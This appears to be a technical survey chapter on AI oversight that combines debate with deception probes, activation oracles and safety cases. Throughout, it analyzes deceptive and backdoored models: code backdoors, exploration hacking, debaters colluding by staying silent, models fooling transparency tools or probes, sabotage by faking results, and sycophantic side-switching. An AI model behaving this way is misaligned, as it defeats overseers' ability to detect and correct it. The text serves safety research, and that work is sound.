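Researchers could train and test all of these detectors because somebody knew the right answers. When a question is beyond human ability, nobody can label answers as true or false for a truth probe. Researchers have two main ways around this. In easy-to-hard generalization, they train the probe on easy questions and hope it also works on hard ones. In unsupervised elicitation, they use the hard questions themselves, without labels.

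The best-known unsupervised probe is contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Collin Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022. It works as follows:

1. Write each question twice, once with "yes" as the answer and once with "no", and record the activations for both.
2. Subtract the average of all the "yes" activations from each "yes" version, and do the same for "no", so that the words themselves leave little trace.
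3. Let the probe assign probabilities p₁ and p₂ that the two versions are true, and adjust its weights to minimize [p₁ − (1 − p₂)]² + min(p₁, p₂)².

The first term is small when the probabilities add up to nearly 1, and the second is small when one of them is close to 0. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. Training therefore fits the probe to a property that one version has and the other lacks. Truth is such a property, but so is "the person mentioned in the prompt agrees with this answer", and the formula does not favour truth.

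Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested how much this matters. They compared probes, including CCS, with methods that only prompt the model, on three challenges, using Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters.

The researchers also tested the methods on text with a feature more salient to the model than truth. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy when the prompt for a school mathematics problem mentioned that a character agreed with one of two solutions. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points. When the researchers asked the methods to sort public statements about politics by factual correctness, nearly every method sorted them by political leaning instead.

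Another challenge was imbalanced training data, which is realistic because most code is harmless. The task was to distinguish malicious computer commands from safe ones. When at least 99% of the training commands were safe, no method that learned from them exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. An easy-to-hard probe, trained only on statements about which of two numbers is larger, reached 0.87 on the larger model but 0.67 on the smaller one. Scores were low even with balanced data. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), a summary on Anthropic's alignment blog, explains that this was partly because the probes responded to features such as the length of an answer.

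For the remaining challenge, the researchers mixed mathematics problems with political opinions that have no correct answer. A good method would be confident about the mathematics and unsure about the opinions. The methods were often about as confident in the opinions as in the mathematics.

The researchers also tried two remedies, but neither was reliable across the three challenges. Ensembles combined the scores of up to 256 probes, in the hope that some of them tracked truth. Combined methods used easy labelled questions to steer an unsupervised probe away from irrelevant features. One type of ensemble was the only method to put factual correctness ahead of political leaning, but it failed a similar test on insulting comments. The study did not include weak-to-strong training or models that try to hide what they know.

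In a debate, the most noticeable features may be which debater made a claim and whether the other accepted it, so an unsupervised probe could easily learn those instead of truth, and no one could tell from its scores. Canavan and colleagues point out that unsupervised methods are most useful when no correct labels exist, but that their failures also go undetected in those cases.

### What one reading is worth

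Suppose that a probe raises an alarm about A's assurance. How likely is it that A is lying? If r is the share of such answers that are lies, t the true positive rate and f the false positive rate, Bayes' rule gives:

P(lie | alarm) = t·r / (t·r + f·(1 − r))

With the corrected catch rate of 73.2%, a false positive rate of 1% and one lie in every 100 answers, this is 0.00732 / (0.00732 + 0.0099), or about 43%. The catch rate of 96% would raise it only to 49%. The result depends much more on how common lies are and how often honest answers trigger an alarm:

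| Share of answers that are lies | Chance of a lie after an alarm, if f is 1% | Chance of a lie after an alarm, if f is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 7% | 1% |
| 1% | 43% | 13% |
| 10% | 89% | 62% |

The judge doesn't know t or f well. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues set their 1% false-alarm rate on ordinary chats. Debaters constantly accuse each other of errors and tricks, so a probe that responds to talk of deception would probably raise more false alarms in debates. If conditions change so much that lies and honest answers trigger alarms equally often, t equals f and an alarm gives the judge no information.

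The engineer also has to infer whether the program is unsafe from evidence about whether A is lying. Suppose that A's beliefs about its own code are right 95% of the time, that it lies 1% of the time by stating the opposite of what it believes, and that the probe works as well as in the first calculation. Before any probe reading, the chance that the assurance is false is 0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.05, or 5.9%. An alarm raises it to about 43%, which is a good reason to spend the afternoon on this program. If the probe raises no alarm, the chance falls only to 5.2%, because nearly all of the remaining risk comes from A's honest mistakes about its code.

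## How could debate and probes be joined in one oversight system?

A probe alarm that raises the engineer's suspicion from 5.9% to 43% is useful only if someone can act on it. The engineer could see the alarm next to the debate, or software could use it to choose which answers need a debate. The debaters could inspect each other's activations and cite what they find, or use a tool that lets them ask questions about the activations in plain language. The probe readings could also be kept out of the debate and used to support a separate part of the case that a system is safe.

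| Design | Who sees the reading of internals | When | What earns the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores beside the transcript | The judge | After the debate | The judge's verdict |
| Probe as a filter | Software that routes answers | Before any debate | The verdict, for answers that reach a debate |
| Mutual inspection | The debaters, who may cite it to the judge | During the debate | The judge's verdict |
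| Questions to internal states | The judge, after she or an opponent asks | During the debate | The judge's verdict |
| Separate evidence | The people who argue that the system is safe | During and after training | The debate verdict alone |

Researchers have published proposals for mutual inspection, cross-examination of a debater, and a safety argument built on debate. The steps below for the other arrangements are based on how debates and probes work, not on a published protocol.

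### Scores beside the transcript

In the simplest design, the debate itself doesn't change:

1. A and B debate whether anyone but the owner can get into an account, while software records their activations.
2. A probe scores each statement.
3. The judge reads the transcript and notes a provisional verdict.
4. She then sees the scores, together with the probe's error rates in earlier debates, and gives a final verdict.
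5. The debater she sides with earns the reward.

The provisional verdict keeps the judge from fixing on the probe scores before she has read the arguments. It also lets the company count how often the scores changed her mind. The scores affect the debaters' reward only through her final verdict, but in training even that indirect effect gives the debaters a reason to keep the scores low.

The design works only if a high probe score indicates the same thing in a debate as it did when researchers tested the probe. This is doubtful when models are assigned sides, as is common in debate experiments. Suppose both models know about a backdoor in the program, and the rules require A to argue that the program is safe. A is lying because it was instructed to, and that is no evidence that it would choose to deceive the engineer.

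A perfect probe for belief would make such a debate unnecessary except where the models were mistaken and the arguing exposed the mistake. The judge could side with whichever debater believes what it writes, and she would be right whenever the models are right. But she could get the same result more simply by asking one model the question and probing its answer.

A probe's AUROC is the chance that it scores a random lie higher than a random honest answer. In a debate with exactly one liar, this is about how often a judge would be right if she ignored the arguments and rejected the debater with the higher score. At 0.96, the low end of what Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues first reported, she would be right about 96% of the time. Judges who read the human debates run by Michael and colleagues were right 84% of the time, though on a different task. Von Klinski and colleagues saw one of the same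 probes fall to 0.44, which would make her right about 44% of the time, worse than chance.

Debates look more like the test that produced the 0.44, because both debaters follow the rules. If the models wrongly believed the program was unsafe, even a good belief probe would flag the wrong debater, because the one assigned to argue the truth would be lying.

A debate transcript may already contain some of the information a belief probe would add. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) gave four models moral dilemmas and contested questions of opinion. They took a model's most common answer over five attempts as its belief, and kept the 145 questions on which every model gave the same answer when the question was reworded. The four models then debated each other, with a weaker model as judge. All four were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed,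 so a judge who sees only the transcript already gets a weak signal of whether a debater believes its side.

In one experiment, GPT-5 compared two arguments by the same model without knowing which was sincere, and it usually preferred the insincere one. It rated the insincere arguments clearer and more relevant, and they tended to cite more evidence. A judge that grades arguments on quality might therefore favor the side the debater doesn't believe, and a working belief probe would help correct for this. The questions had no correct answers, so the experiment couldn't measure how often the judge was right. The judge also took the same side in about 85% of debates on a given question, regardless of who was arguing, so the debaters' beliefs could have decided only a minority of verdicts.

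Letting each model argue for its own view, as Elasky and colleagues did, would avoid assigning models to lie, but Carro and colleagues found that models do not reliably choose the side they believe. The models often switched to the judge's side when a description of her suggested that she disagreed with them, and they rarely switched when they had no description. A company using this format would have to hide the judge's opinions from the debaters.

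The system could also keep the assigned sides and use the probe after the debate instead. The engineer would open a new conversation with A, ask for its honest opinion of the program, and run the probe on that answer. No rule tells A to lie in that conversation, so its assigned side in the debate would not explain a lie.

### A probe that decides what gets debated

The activations a probe reads already exist once a model has written an answer, so scoring an answer takes little extra compute. A debate takes several more model responses and some of the judge's time. A company could therefore score every answer, accept the low-scoring ones and send the rest to a debate or an expert reviewer. The reviewer should see the flagged answer but not its score, so that the score doesn't influence her verdict.

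Suppose the company handles 1,000 answers a day, 10 of them lies, and the probe has the corrected catch rate of 73.2% and a false positive rate of 1%. The probe flags about 7 lies and 10 honest answers, so the company runs 17 debates a day instead of 1,000. If a debate exposes 80% of the lies that reach it, the company catches about 6 of the 10. Running 17 debates a day on randomly chosen answers would expose only about one lie a week, so filtering with the probe exposes roughly 40 times as many lies per debate.

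Debate cannot expose the 3 lies that the probe passed, which limits the share of lies the system can catch. The system's catch rate is t·d, where t is the probe's true positive rate and d is the share of flagged lies that debate exposes. Even if debate exposed every flagged lie, the catch rate would be only 73.2%. Lowering the probe's threshold raises t but also increases the number of debates.

The filter's bigger weakness is that it misses honest mistakes. If the model's beliefs are right 95% of the time, about 59 of the 1,000 answers are false, and the probe sends only about 7 of those to a debate. It passes the other 52 or so, nearly all because the model believes them. The critics in Elasky and colleagues' experiments helped judges by finding errors in solutions to programming problems and puzzles, but a deception filter would rarely send such errors to a critic. So this kind of filter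 suits a company that fears deliberate sabotage more than bugs.

Reviewers also have to check some of the answers that the probe passed, or nobody will know when it stops working. If they checked ten a day and never made a mistake, they would find a missed lie about once every five weeks while the probe works. If the probe broke down completely and flagged lies no more often than honest answers, they would still find only one every ten days. The company could rely on a useless probe for weeks before the difference became clear.

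This setup does not reward or punish the model if the filter runs only on finished answers. If the filter also runs during training, the debate verdict sets the reward for flagged answers, and all other answers get a default reward. This gives the model an incentive to keep its answers below the flagging threshold, which it can do without becoming honest.

### Debaters that inspect each other

Irving and colleagues' 2018 suggestion that debaters could see each other's activations took up only a few lines. Evan Hubinger, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, worked out a fuller version. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, described a procedure with three components:

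1. A developer trains a model, called Alice, by having it debate a second copy, called Bob, and rewarding whichever one persuades a human judge.
2. Each debater may put questions to earlier versions of the other, and the judge sees the answers.
3. Each debater also gets transparency tools, meaning tools for examining a network's internals. It can win by showing the judge evidence of deceptive or otherwise dangerous thinking in its opponent.

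The second component lets a debater inspect its opponent as it was at any earlier point in the debate, though the reward still depends only on who wins. In the login example, B could examine A's activations from when A wrote its assurance and tell the engineer that the activations resemble those of models known to be hiding code.

Hubinger assessed each proposal on four criteria, and different components of the design matter for different criteria. Outer alignment, which means that the objective used in training is one people would want a model to pursue, depends on the debate game. The first debater chooses its position, so if honest and helpful advice is the most likely way to win, a user can ask for the first debater's position and trust it. Hubinger considered it very much an open question whether such advice is the most likely to win. Some positions may be harder to defend than others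 whether or not they are true, for instance because the argument has more parts. Cross-examination is partly meant to reduce this problem.

Inner alignment is the question of whether training produces a model that really pursues the objective or one that only acts as if it does, for reasons of its own. The transparency tools are meant to check this. Elsewhere in the same work, Hubinger doubted that people could catch a deceptive model by inspecting it after training, since it might be trying to fool the tools, and thought the checks probably had to be part of training. Debate offers a way to do that because it rewards one model for examining another throughout training.

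The two remaining criteria are whether training by debate is practical and whether the resulting model is useful. Self-play, in which a model trains against copies of itself, had worked well in Go, Dota 2 and StarCraft, which made training by debate look practical. But those games don't need a human judge, and a person can judge far fewer debates than a computer can score games of Go. A second model could learn to imitate the judge, but this would raise new safety concerns. In theory, cross-examination lets debate settle a wider range of problems, which would make the model more useful, though Hubinger warned that this might mean little for real models of limited ability.

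One of the two obstacles Hubinger saw to the transparency component was defining which deception to prohibit. The second debater must defend an answer it considers less likely, so it has to make arguments it doesn't believe. A rule against all deception would punish it for doing its assigned task. The rule would need to permit this deception but still exclude a model that is deceiving its developers. Hubinger tentatively suggested requiring that a model care only about the current debate and not about anything after it, though he thought this might be hard to enforce.

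The other obstacle is that the debaters would have to learn to inspect each other. They would need to discover how to use the tools, that using them wins debates, and which patterns count as bad. Examples of successful detection require deceptive models, which the developer wants to avoid producing.

The engineer judging the debate cannot read activations, so B could describe them however it liked. Software could confirm that a cited reading is genuine, as it confirmed quotations in Khan and colleagues' debates, but not what the reading means. B could also try many tools and cite only the one that incriminates A, unless the rules fixed in advance which tools count. *Research agenda interpretive debate* warns that two versions of the same experiment on a model's internals can lead to opposite findings. It proposes using debate for such questions, including what motivates a model, where there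 is no correct answer to check against. Under this proposal, the debaters would argue about what a reading means as well as about the program, so the judge would have a second hard question to decide.

#### Debate about weights

A related idea concerns a model's weights, the numbers fixed by training, rather than its activations, which change from one text to the next. The seventh project proposed in Richard Ngo's *Some conceptual alignment research projects* (2022) is a blog post explaining "debate on weights" more thoroughly. The one-line entry doesn't describe a protocol.

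A commenter objected that the idea is useful only if the debaters are not deceptively aligned. A deceptively aligned model behaves well in training only so that it can pursue other aims later. The commenter argued that such debaters have no incentive to expose each other's weaknesses, so giving them the ability to do so achieves little, and that assuming the debaters are not deceptive skips the hard part of the problem. The commenter did grant that debate about weights could in principle add something to interpretability tools, since the best honest play would include building any useful tools that did not yet exist.

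The person who replied in the thread did not dispute that the method could fail, but argued that no work would look useful if it had to prevent every catastrophe. On this view, a method is useful if it raises the level of capability at which models become dangerous, ideally far enough for AI systems to take over much of the research on making AI safe. The commenter remained sceptical that debate would get that far.

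The objection is strong but not conclusive. Debate is zero-sum, so a debater that withholds winning evidence gives up reward, and training should favour variants that use it. The silence can last only if the debaters almost never expose each other, because training can't reinforce behaviour that doesn't occur. Two copies of one model might both stay silent without communicating. An inspector with a different origin would be less likely to share the same hidden aim, but it might also be worse at interpreting the other model.

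Progress since then has been slow. *A retrospective of Richard Ngo's 2022 list* (2026) reports that nobody seems to have written the explanation, and calls rigorous debates about weights implausible given the state of interpretability research. It suggests the project might still be worth handing to AI systems once they can do such work.

### Questioning a debater's internal states

Debaters could ask questions about a probe's reading as well as inspect it. This would be based on cross-examination, a rule that Barnes, Christiano and colleagues devised at OpenAI in 2019 for debates about physics problems and described in *Writeup*. Dishonest debaters had been winning by using words with two meanings. In one debate, an iceberg with a large air bubble floats in a tub, and a debater argues that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the tub overflows.

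If "the iceberg" means only the ice, it does displace more water, but the total displacement need not rise, so the tub need not overflow. If it means the ice and the air together, a rise in displacement would make the tub overflow, but displacement does not rise. The dishonest debater switches between the two meanings to answer each objection. The honest debater can explain the switch, but not reliably within 250 characters to a judge who finds the physics confusing.

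Cross-examination deals with this in four steps:

1. The honest debater picks an earlier statement by its opponent.
2. The system restores a copy of the opponent as it was just after making that statement.
3. The copy answers a short question, such as whether "the iceberg" includes the air, without knowing how the debate continued.
4. The honest debater may repeat the question about ten times and show the judge any of the answers.

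The copies cannot communicate, so they cannot adjust their answers to the coming attack. If their answers are consistent, the dishonest debater is committed to one meaning, and the honest debater attacks the step that fails under that meaning. If their answers conflict, the judge sees the contradiction. The questioning happens outside the main debate and takes almost none of the judge's time. For human debaters, who cannot be copied, Barnes and colleagues suggested teams of two, with one partner out of the room until a disputed question comes up.

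In theory, the rule expands the class of problems that debate can settle from PSPACE to NEXP, which includes problems whose solutions are exponentially long. The solution doesn't have to appear in the transcript, because the questions commit the debater to every part of it. In practice, a debater might evade the questions, and a copy of the debater can tell the same lie every time.

With an activation-to-text tool, the opponent or the judge would still choose a statement and a question, but a second model would answer instead of A, using the activations recorded when A wrote the statement. A could not refuse, evade the question or prepare a consistent story. If A's activations contain information about a backdoor that A would deny under cross-examination, the tool might still report the backdoor.

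However, a contradiction between A and the tool is weaker evidence against A than a contradiction between two copies of A. A is responsible for both copies' answers, but it can reasonably blame the tool, which may be the one that is wrong. The rule about repeating questions also becomes dangerous. If 5% of the tool's answers contain a false accusation and the errors are independent, an opponent who asks ten times has about a 40% chance of getting at least one false accusation to show the judge. The judge should therefore see every answer. The NEXP result doesn't show that this setup is reliable, because its proof relies on answers from the debater itself.

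#### Activation oracles

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer questions about another model's activations. An oracle starts as a copy of the model it will examine. To use it, a researcher records activations from a middle layer of the suspect model and writes a prompt with the layer's number, one placeholder for each recorded list, and a question. Near the start of the oracle's own processing, software changes the activations at each placeholder:

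h′ = h + |h| · v/|v|

Here h is the oracle's own list of activations at the placeholder, v is the recorded list, and |h| and |v| are their lengths as vectors. The formula scales v to the same length as h before adding it. If |h| is 10 and |v| is 200, the software divides v by 20. The oracle then continues as if the recorded activations were part of its prompt.

The training set contained about a million examples of three kinds. Some asked about instructions the model had received, such as what tone to adopt. Others asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether a statement was true. In the rest, the oracle had to predict up to 20 word pieces before or after those whose activations were recorded, a task that needs no human labels. The researchers then tested oracles on models that concealed information. One had learned to give hints about a word, such as "tree", without ever using it. Given activations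 from a conversation that did not contain the word, the oracle named it 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier tool for reading internals.

An oracle can also answer correctly by reconstructing the surrounding text from the activations and relying on that alone, as *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out. Such an answer gives a judge who already has the transcript no new information, yet it looks like independent confirmation.

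#### Natural-language autoencoders

Oracles learn from questions whose answers researchers already know. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) removed that requirement in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One model, the verbalizer, turns a list of activations h into a written description z, and a second, the reconstructor, tries to recover the list from the description alone. Training adjusts both to reduce |h − R(z)|², where R(z) is the reconstruction. Anthropic's shorter account, *Natural language autoencoders*, explains that nobody can check a description directly because nobody knows what an activation encodes. The reconstruction serves as an indirect check.

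The researchers measured success as the share of the variation in activations that the reconstructions captured. Always guessing the average would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. After learning to summarize text, the pairs of models scored 0.3 to 0.4, and their scores later rose to 0.6 to 0.8. The formula doesn't require the descriptions to be true or even readable, since the two models could in principle develop a code that only they can interpret. The initial summarizing exercise and a penalty for drifting too far kept the descriptions in ordinary language.

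The autoencoder's descriptions still contain invented details. For a text about a historical dynasty, a description might name a king whom the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme is usually right even when the details are wrong, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs over several neighbouring word pieces. An autoencoder also can't answer questions. An opponent can choose which of A's words to examine but has to accept the description it produces, so an oracle is better suited to cross-examination.

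Either tool would be safest as a source of leads. If an oracle's answer pointed to the password-reset function, the engineer could read that function, and a false lead would waste a few minutes. If the oracle reported only that A intends to deceive her, she would have nothing to check. Such tools may add little to a careful reading of the text. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) found no benefit from them in predicting how changes to a prompt would affect a model's behaviour.

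### Separate evidence for a safety case

Debate and readings of a model's internals can also work together without a judge seeing both. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, outlines one for a slightly superhuman model that does AI research inside a company. It addresses the danger that the model might sabotage the research, for example by faking results.

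In the sketch, the model works in an offline datacentre for perhaps 12 hours at a time, sends out a research paper, and starts afresh after a reset. It learns through debate to give correct answers, and debate training continues while it works. The developer has to defend four claims:

1. Training has taught the model to play the debate game about as well as it can be played.
2. A model that plays this well gives wrong answers in no more than a small share of cases.
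3. The share of wrong answers stays small during use, because training continues.
4. That many wrong answers cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

The theory of debate supports the second claim. Buhl and colleagues had prover-estimator debate in mind, and their argument also requires human judges whose errors are not systematic. To support the first claim, the developer must rule out exploration hacking, in which a model avoids certain strategies during training so that training never reinforces them. For instance, a debater might never use a good counterargument that it doesn't want people to know about. Two debaters that never expose each other would also be exploration hacking.

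Buhl and colleagues strongly expect that ruling out exploration hacking will take new white-box techniques, which examine the model's internals. One early idea is to use interpretability to estimate whether training settled because the model had found its best play or because it had stopped trying alternatives. Another, which needs no access to internals, is to hold one debater fixed, train the other against it, and see whether the fixed debater's reward drops. The researchers do not yet know how to get a reliable guarantee against exploration hacking, and they call this a major gap in the argument.

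The white-box tools in this sketch only need to establish whether training left large rewards unclaimed, whereas the deception probes discussed so far try to detect whether A is lying in a given sentence. The researchers see this difference as an advantage, because reward is well defined while "scheming" is not. But it also means that a better lie detector would not be enough by itself.

The reward can come from debate verdicts alone, without using the probe readings. This removes the pressure on the model to evade the probes, at least as long as the developer does not keep retraining until the readings look good.

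Splitting the work this way makes the argument depend on both methods. If each of the four claims independently had a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all four were true would be only 66%. Good white-box evidence for the first claim cannot make up for a debate protocol that rewards wrong answers. If the reward is faulty, a model that explores more thoroughly may just get better at exploiting it.

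Buhl and colleagues also mention a looser combination, in which evidence from a model's internals forms a second, independent argument that the system is safe. Several flawed arguments could together make a decent case, provided they don't have the same flaws.

The sketch would not cover the login program, because its fourth claim assumes that serious harm takes many bad actions, and a single backdoor is enough to let an intruder into every account. The claim works in cases where, for example, a model takes 400 actions between resets and at most 1% are bad. That allows about 4 bad actions, which is harmless if sabotage takes 20. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that their argument fails where one mistake can do great damage, and that with current techniques it is not strong even where a single mistake does little damage. For the harder setting, they again hope to use white-box methods, which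 might find the circumstances in which a model would behave badly so that developers could train on them in advance.

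## When do two imperfect signals add up to better judgment?

Running a debate and a probe together takes more resources than running either alone, so the combination has to improve the judge's verdicts enough to justify the extra resources. It may not, even if debate and probes both work. The probe might mostly catch false claims that the debate had already exposed, or the judge might have no good way to decide which to trust when the two conflict.

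### The interaction term

Whether debate and a probe are complements depends on the judge's accuracy under four conditions:

interaction = both − debate alone − probe alone + neither

Debate adds (debate alone − neither) for a judge without a probe and (both − probe alone) for a judge with one. The interaction term is the second gain minus the first. Debate and the probe are complements if this term is positive, meaning that debate helps more when the judge also has a probe, and substitutes if it is negative.

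*Informational Substitutes* (Chen and Waggoner, 2017) gives an extreme example of each, which coins can illustrate. Suppose you have to guess how a coin landed, and two witnesses saw it. Either witness makes you certain and the other then adds nothing, so the interaction is 100 − 100 − 100 + 50 = −50 percentage points. Now suppose you have to guess whether two coins match, and each witness saw only one. One witness leaves you at 50%, but both make you certain, so the interaction is 100 − 50 − 50 + 50 = +50 points.

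### A four-arm experiment

An experiment to measure the interaction would need claims whose truth the researchers know and the judges cannot check. It would run as follows:

1. Assign each judge and claim at random to one of four conditions: the claim alone, the claim with a debate, the claim with a probe reading, or the claim with both.
2. In the conditions with a probe, tell the judge how often it misses false claims and how often it flags true ones.
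3. Record each verdict and the judge's confidence in it.
4. Compute the accuracy in each condition and the interaction term.

Experiments should also test judges with neither debate nor probes, because judges often know some of the answers already. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, GPT-5.2 was right 84.9% of the time before a debate and 90.4% after it. Claude Sonnet 4 went from 85.3% to 78.9%, although that drop could be chance. If an experiment reported only the accuracy after debate, readers could mistake what the judges already knew for an effect of the debate.

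The experiment also has to be large, because the interaction term combines the random error of four measurements. If the true accuracies were 50%, 75%, 85% and 85%, the researchers would need about 1,060 independent judgments per condition to estimate the interaction to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. Comparing debate with no debate to the same precision would require about 670 per condition.

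Testing debate and probes separately cannot replace testing them together. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) considers several advisers who all give calibrated probabilities. Any rule for combining their yes-or-no predictions that is guaranteed to do no worse than the least accurate adviser must essentially always follow the same adviser. To do better, the judge has to know how the advisers' answers are correlated, which requires running them on the same cases.

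### When half of the claims are false

Suppose that half of all claims are false. After a debate, the judge is right 75% of the time, on true and false claims alike. The probe flags 80% of false claims and 10% of true ones, and its errors are independent of the judge's. Out of 2,000 claims, the results would be:

| Judge after the debate | Probe | False claims | True claims | Best verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
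| Rejects | Alarm | 600 | 25 | Reject |
| Accepts | Alarm | 200 | 75 | Reject |
| Rejects | No alarm | 150 | 225 | Accept |
| Accepts | No alarm | 50 | 675 | Accept |

The best verdict follows the probe in every row because the probe's evidence is stronger than the judge's. The likelihood ratio measures this strength by dividing how often a signal occurs for false claims by how often it occurs for true ones. The judge rejects 75% of false claims and 25% of true ones, a ratio of 3. The probe flags 80% of false claims and 10% of true ones, a ratio of 8. When the judge accepts a claim and the probe flags it, the odds are 8 to 3 that the claim is false, a probability of 73%. When the judge rejects a claim and the probe doesn't flag it, the missing flag is 4.5 times as likely for a true claim as for a false one (90% against 20%), so the odds are 4.5 to 3 that the claim is true, a probability of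 60%.

Following the probe gives the right verdict on 1,700 of the 2,000 claims, or 85%, the same accuracy the probe achieves without debate. The interaction is 85 − 75 − 85 + 50 = −25 points, so debate and the probe are substitutes, even though each beats guessing by a wide margin.

The debate still shows which verdicts to trust. The judge and the probe agree on 67.5% of claims, and 94% of those shared verdicts are correct. When they disagree, the probe is right only 65% of the time. If an expert settled every disagreement correctly, overall accuracy would rise to 96%. Without debates, the best use of the same expert time would be to check claims that the probe did not flag, which would bring accuracy to 91%. Debate thus adds about 5 points by showing the expert which claims to check. The interaction between debate and the probe is still negative, at about −12 points, because debate would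 add 17 points if the expert had no probe.

### When false claims are rare

The same judge and probe can be complements if fewer claims are false. Suppose 10% are false, so the odds that a claim is false start at 1 to 9. A rejection by the judge raises the odds to 3 to 9 (a 25% probability), and a probe alarm raises them to 8 to 9 (47%). Both probabilities are below 50%, so someone with only one of the signals should accept every claim and would be right 90% of the time, the same as with no signal. When the judge rejects a claim and the probe also raises an alarm, the odds reach 24 to 9 (73%), and rejecting the claim becomes the better choice. Using both signals therefore raises accuracy to 93.75%, and the interaction is 93.75 − 90 − 90 + 90 = +3.75 points.

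*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example. A disease affects one person in 1,000, and a doctor and an AI system each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. One flag means only a 6.5% chance of disease, which is too low to start treatment. Two independent flags raise it to 83.1%. Hidden backdoors are presumably rare too, but researchers often use balanced test sets. An experiment in which half the claims are false could therefore make debate and probes look like substitutes when they would be complements in practice.

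How bad an error would be also matters. If the engineer would hold back the login program at a 20% risk of a backdoor, either signal alone would be enough to make her do so at a 10% base rate, and she would need the other less. For this reason, Chen and Waggoner define complements and substitutes relative to a particular decision. They asked whether any nontrivial signals are substitutes in every decision problem, and the answer was largely no.

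### Errors that the judge and the probe share

Independent errors are a generous assumption. An honest mistake by A, for instance, escapes a deception probe and may also be too subtle for B to notice. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for how often two checkers are wrong together:

both wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ·√(p₁(1 − p₁)·p₂(1 − p₂))

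Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates, and ρ is the correlation between the errors. In the example, the judge misses 25% of false claims and the probe misses 20%. If ρ is 0, both miss 5% of them. If ρ is 0.25, both miss 9.3%. When half of all claims are false and the correlation is the same for true and false claims, the results are:

| Correlation of errors | Judge and probe agree | Shared verdicts that are correct | Accuracy if an expert settles all disagreements |
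|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67.5% | 94% | 96% |
| 0.25 | 75% | 90% | 92% |
| 0.5 | 83% | 86% | 89% |

As the correlation grows, the two signals agree more often, but their agreement is weaker evidence. When only 10% of claims are false, a correlation of 0.25 cuts the gain of using both signals from 3.75 points to about 1.3.

Gorbett and colleagues measured such correlations by having 15 open models assess the same claims, comparing the models' written answers with linear probes on their activations. Two models' probes accepted the same false claim 9.1% of the time, compared with 13.3% for written answers. The probes did better only because each was more accurate. Their errors were about as correlated (0.28) as those of the written answers (0.25), and disagreement between two probes revealed only about 40% of the better one's errors. These figures only compare signals of the same kind, so the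 correlation between a probe and a debate judge could be higher or lower.

Part of the overlap in errors can be measured without knowing any correct answers. Gorbett and colleagues presented a claim and its opposite separately, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72." If two checkers each accept both claims, they share an error, because one of the claims is false. A company could use this test on questions that nobody can label, but the test would miss every case in which the judge and the probe consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one.

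Correlation also affects simple rules for combining alarms. If the judge and the probe in the example err independently, rejecting only the claims that both consider false catches 60% of false claims and rejects 2.5% of true ones. Rejecting a claim when either considers it false catches 95% of false claims but rejects 32.5% of true ones. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) concludes from a small test on a grammar task that requiring two alarms helps when false alarms are uncorrelated, and accepting either one helps when misses are uncorrelated. In that test, requiring agreement between a monitor of internal features and a hand-written text rule eliminated false alarms. But the text rule raised no false alarms by itself, so the result was guaranteed and is weak evidence about less reliable monitors.

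### Judges who combine signals badly

Chen and Waggoner prove that extra information never hurts an ideal decision-maker, on average, because she can ignore it. A real judge can use it badly and do worse. If the judge in the balanced example settled her disagreements with the probe by tossing a coin, she would be right 80% of the time, which is worse than the probe alone.

Amin and colleagues study a subtler mistake, in which a person treats two sources as independent although they partly rely on the same evidence. They use λ for the share of the AI system's evidence that the person already has. If λ is below 1/2, the AI system's advice always helps, even though she counts some evidence twice. Above 1/2, the advice helps only if its precision exceeds (2λ − 1) times the combined precision of her own evidence and prior knowledge. With λ at 0.75, the advice must be more than half as precise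 as what she already had. The result is about estimates of a quantity with normally distributed errors, but the same danger applies to yes-or-no verdicts. An activation oracle that merely reconstructs the debate from A's activations could make the judge more confident without giving her any new information.

The four-arm experiment can show whether a probe is uninformative or judges are misusing a good one. Researchers would calculate the best accuracy obtainable from the debate verdicts alone, and then from the verdicts and probe scores together. The difference estimates how much the probe could improve accuracy, and the judges' results show how much of that improvement they achieved. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) develops a general measure of how much a signal could add to the decisions that a person or AI system already makes.

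### How debate could make a probe more useful

Debate could also help to build the probe, though the examples so far treat the two as fixed signals. Probes need labelled examples, and on questions beyond human ability a debate may be the best available source of labels. Elasky and colleagues studied debate as a way for a weak judge to label a stronger model's answers, but they tested only the labels, not a probe trained on them.

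Suppose a judge mislabels 40% of answers without a debate and 25% with one, and a probe learns from the difference between the average activations of the two labelled groups. If the groups are equally large and the mislabelling is random, a share e of wrong labels shrinks the measured difference to (1 − 2e) times its true size without changing its direction. The measured difference is then a fifth of its true size without debates and half with them. The number of examples needed to distinguish it from noise grows with the inverse square of its size, so the probe would need about six times as many labels if the judge had no debates.

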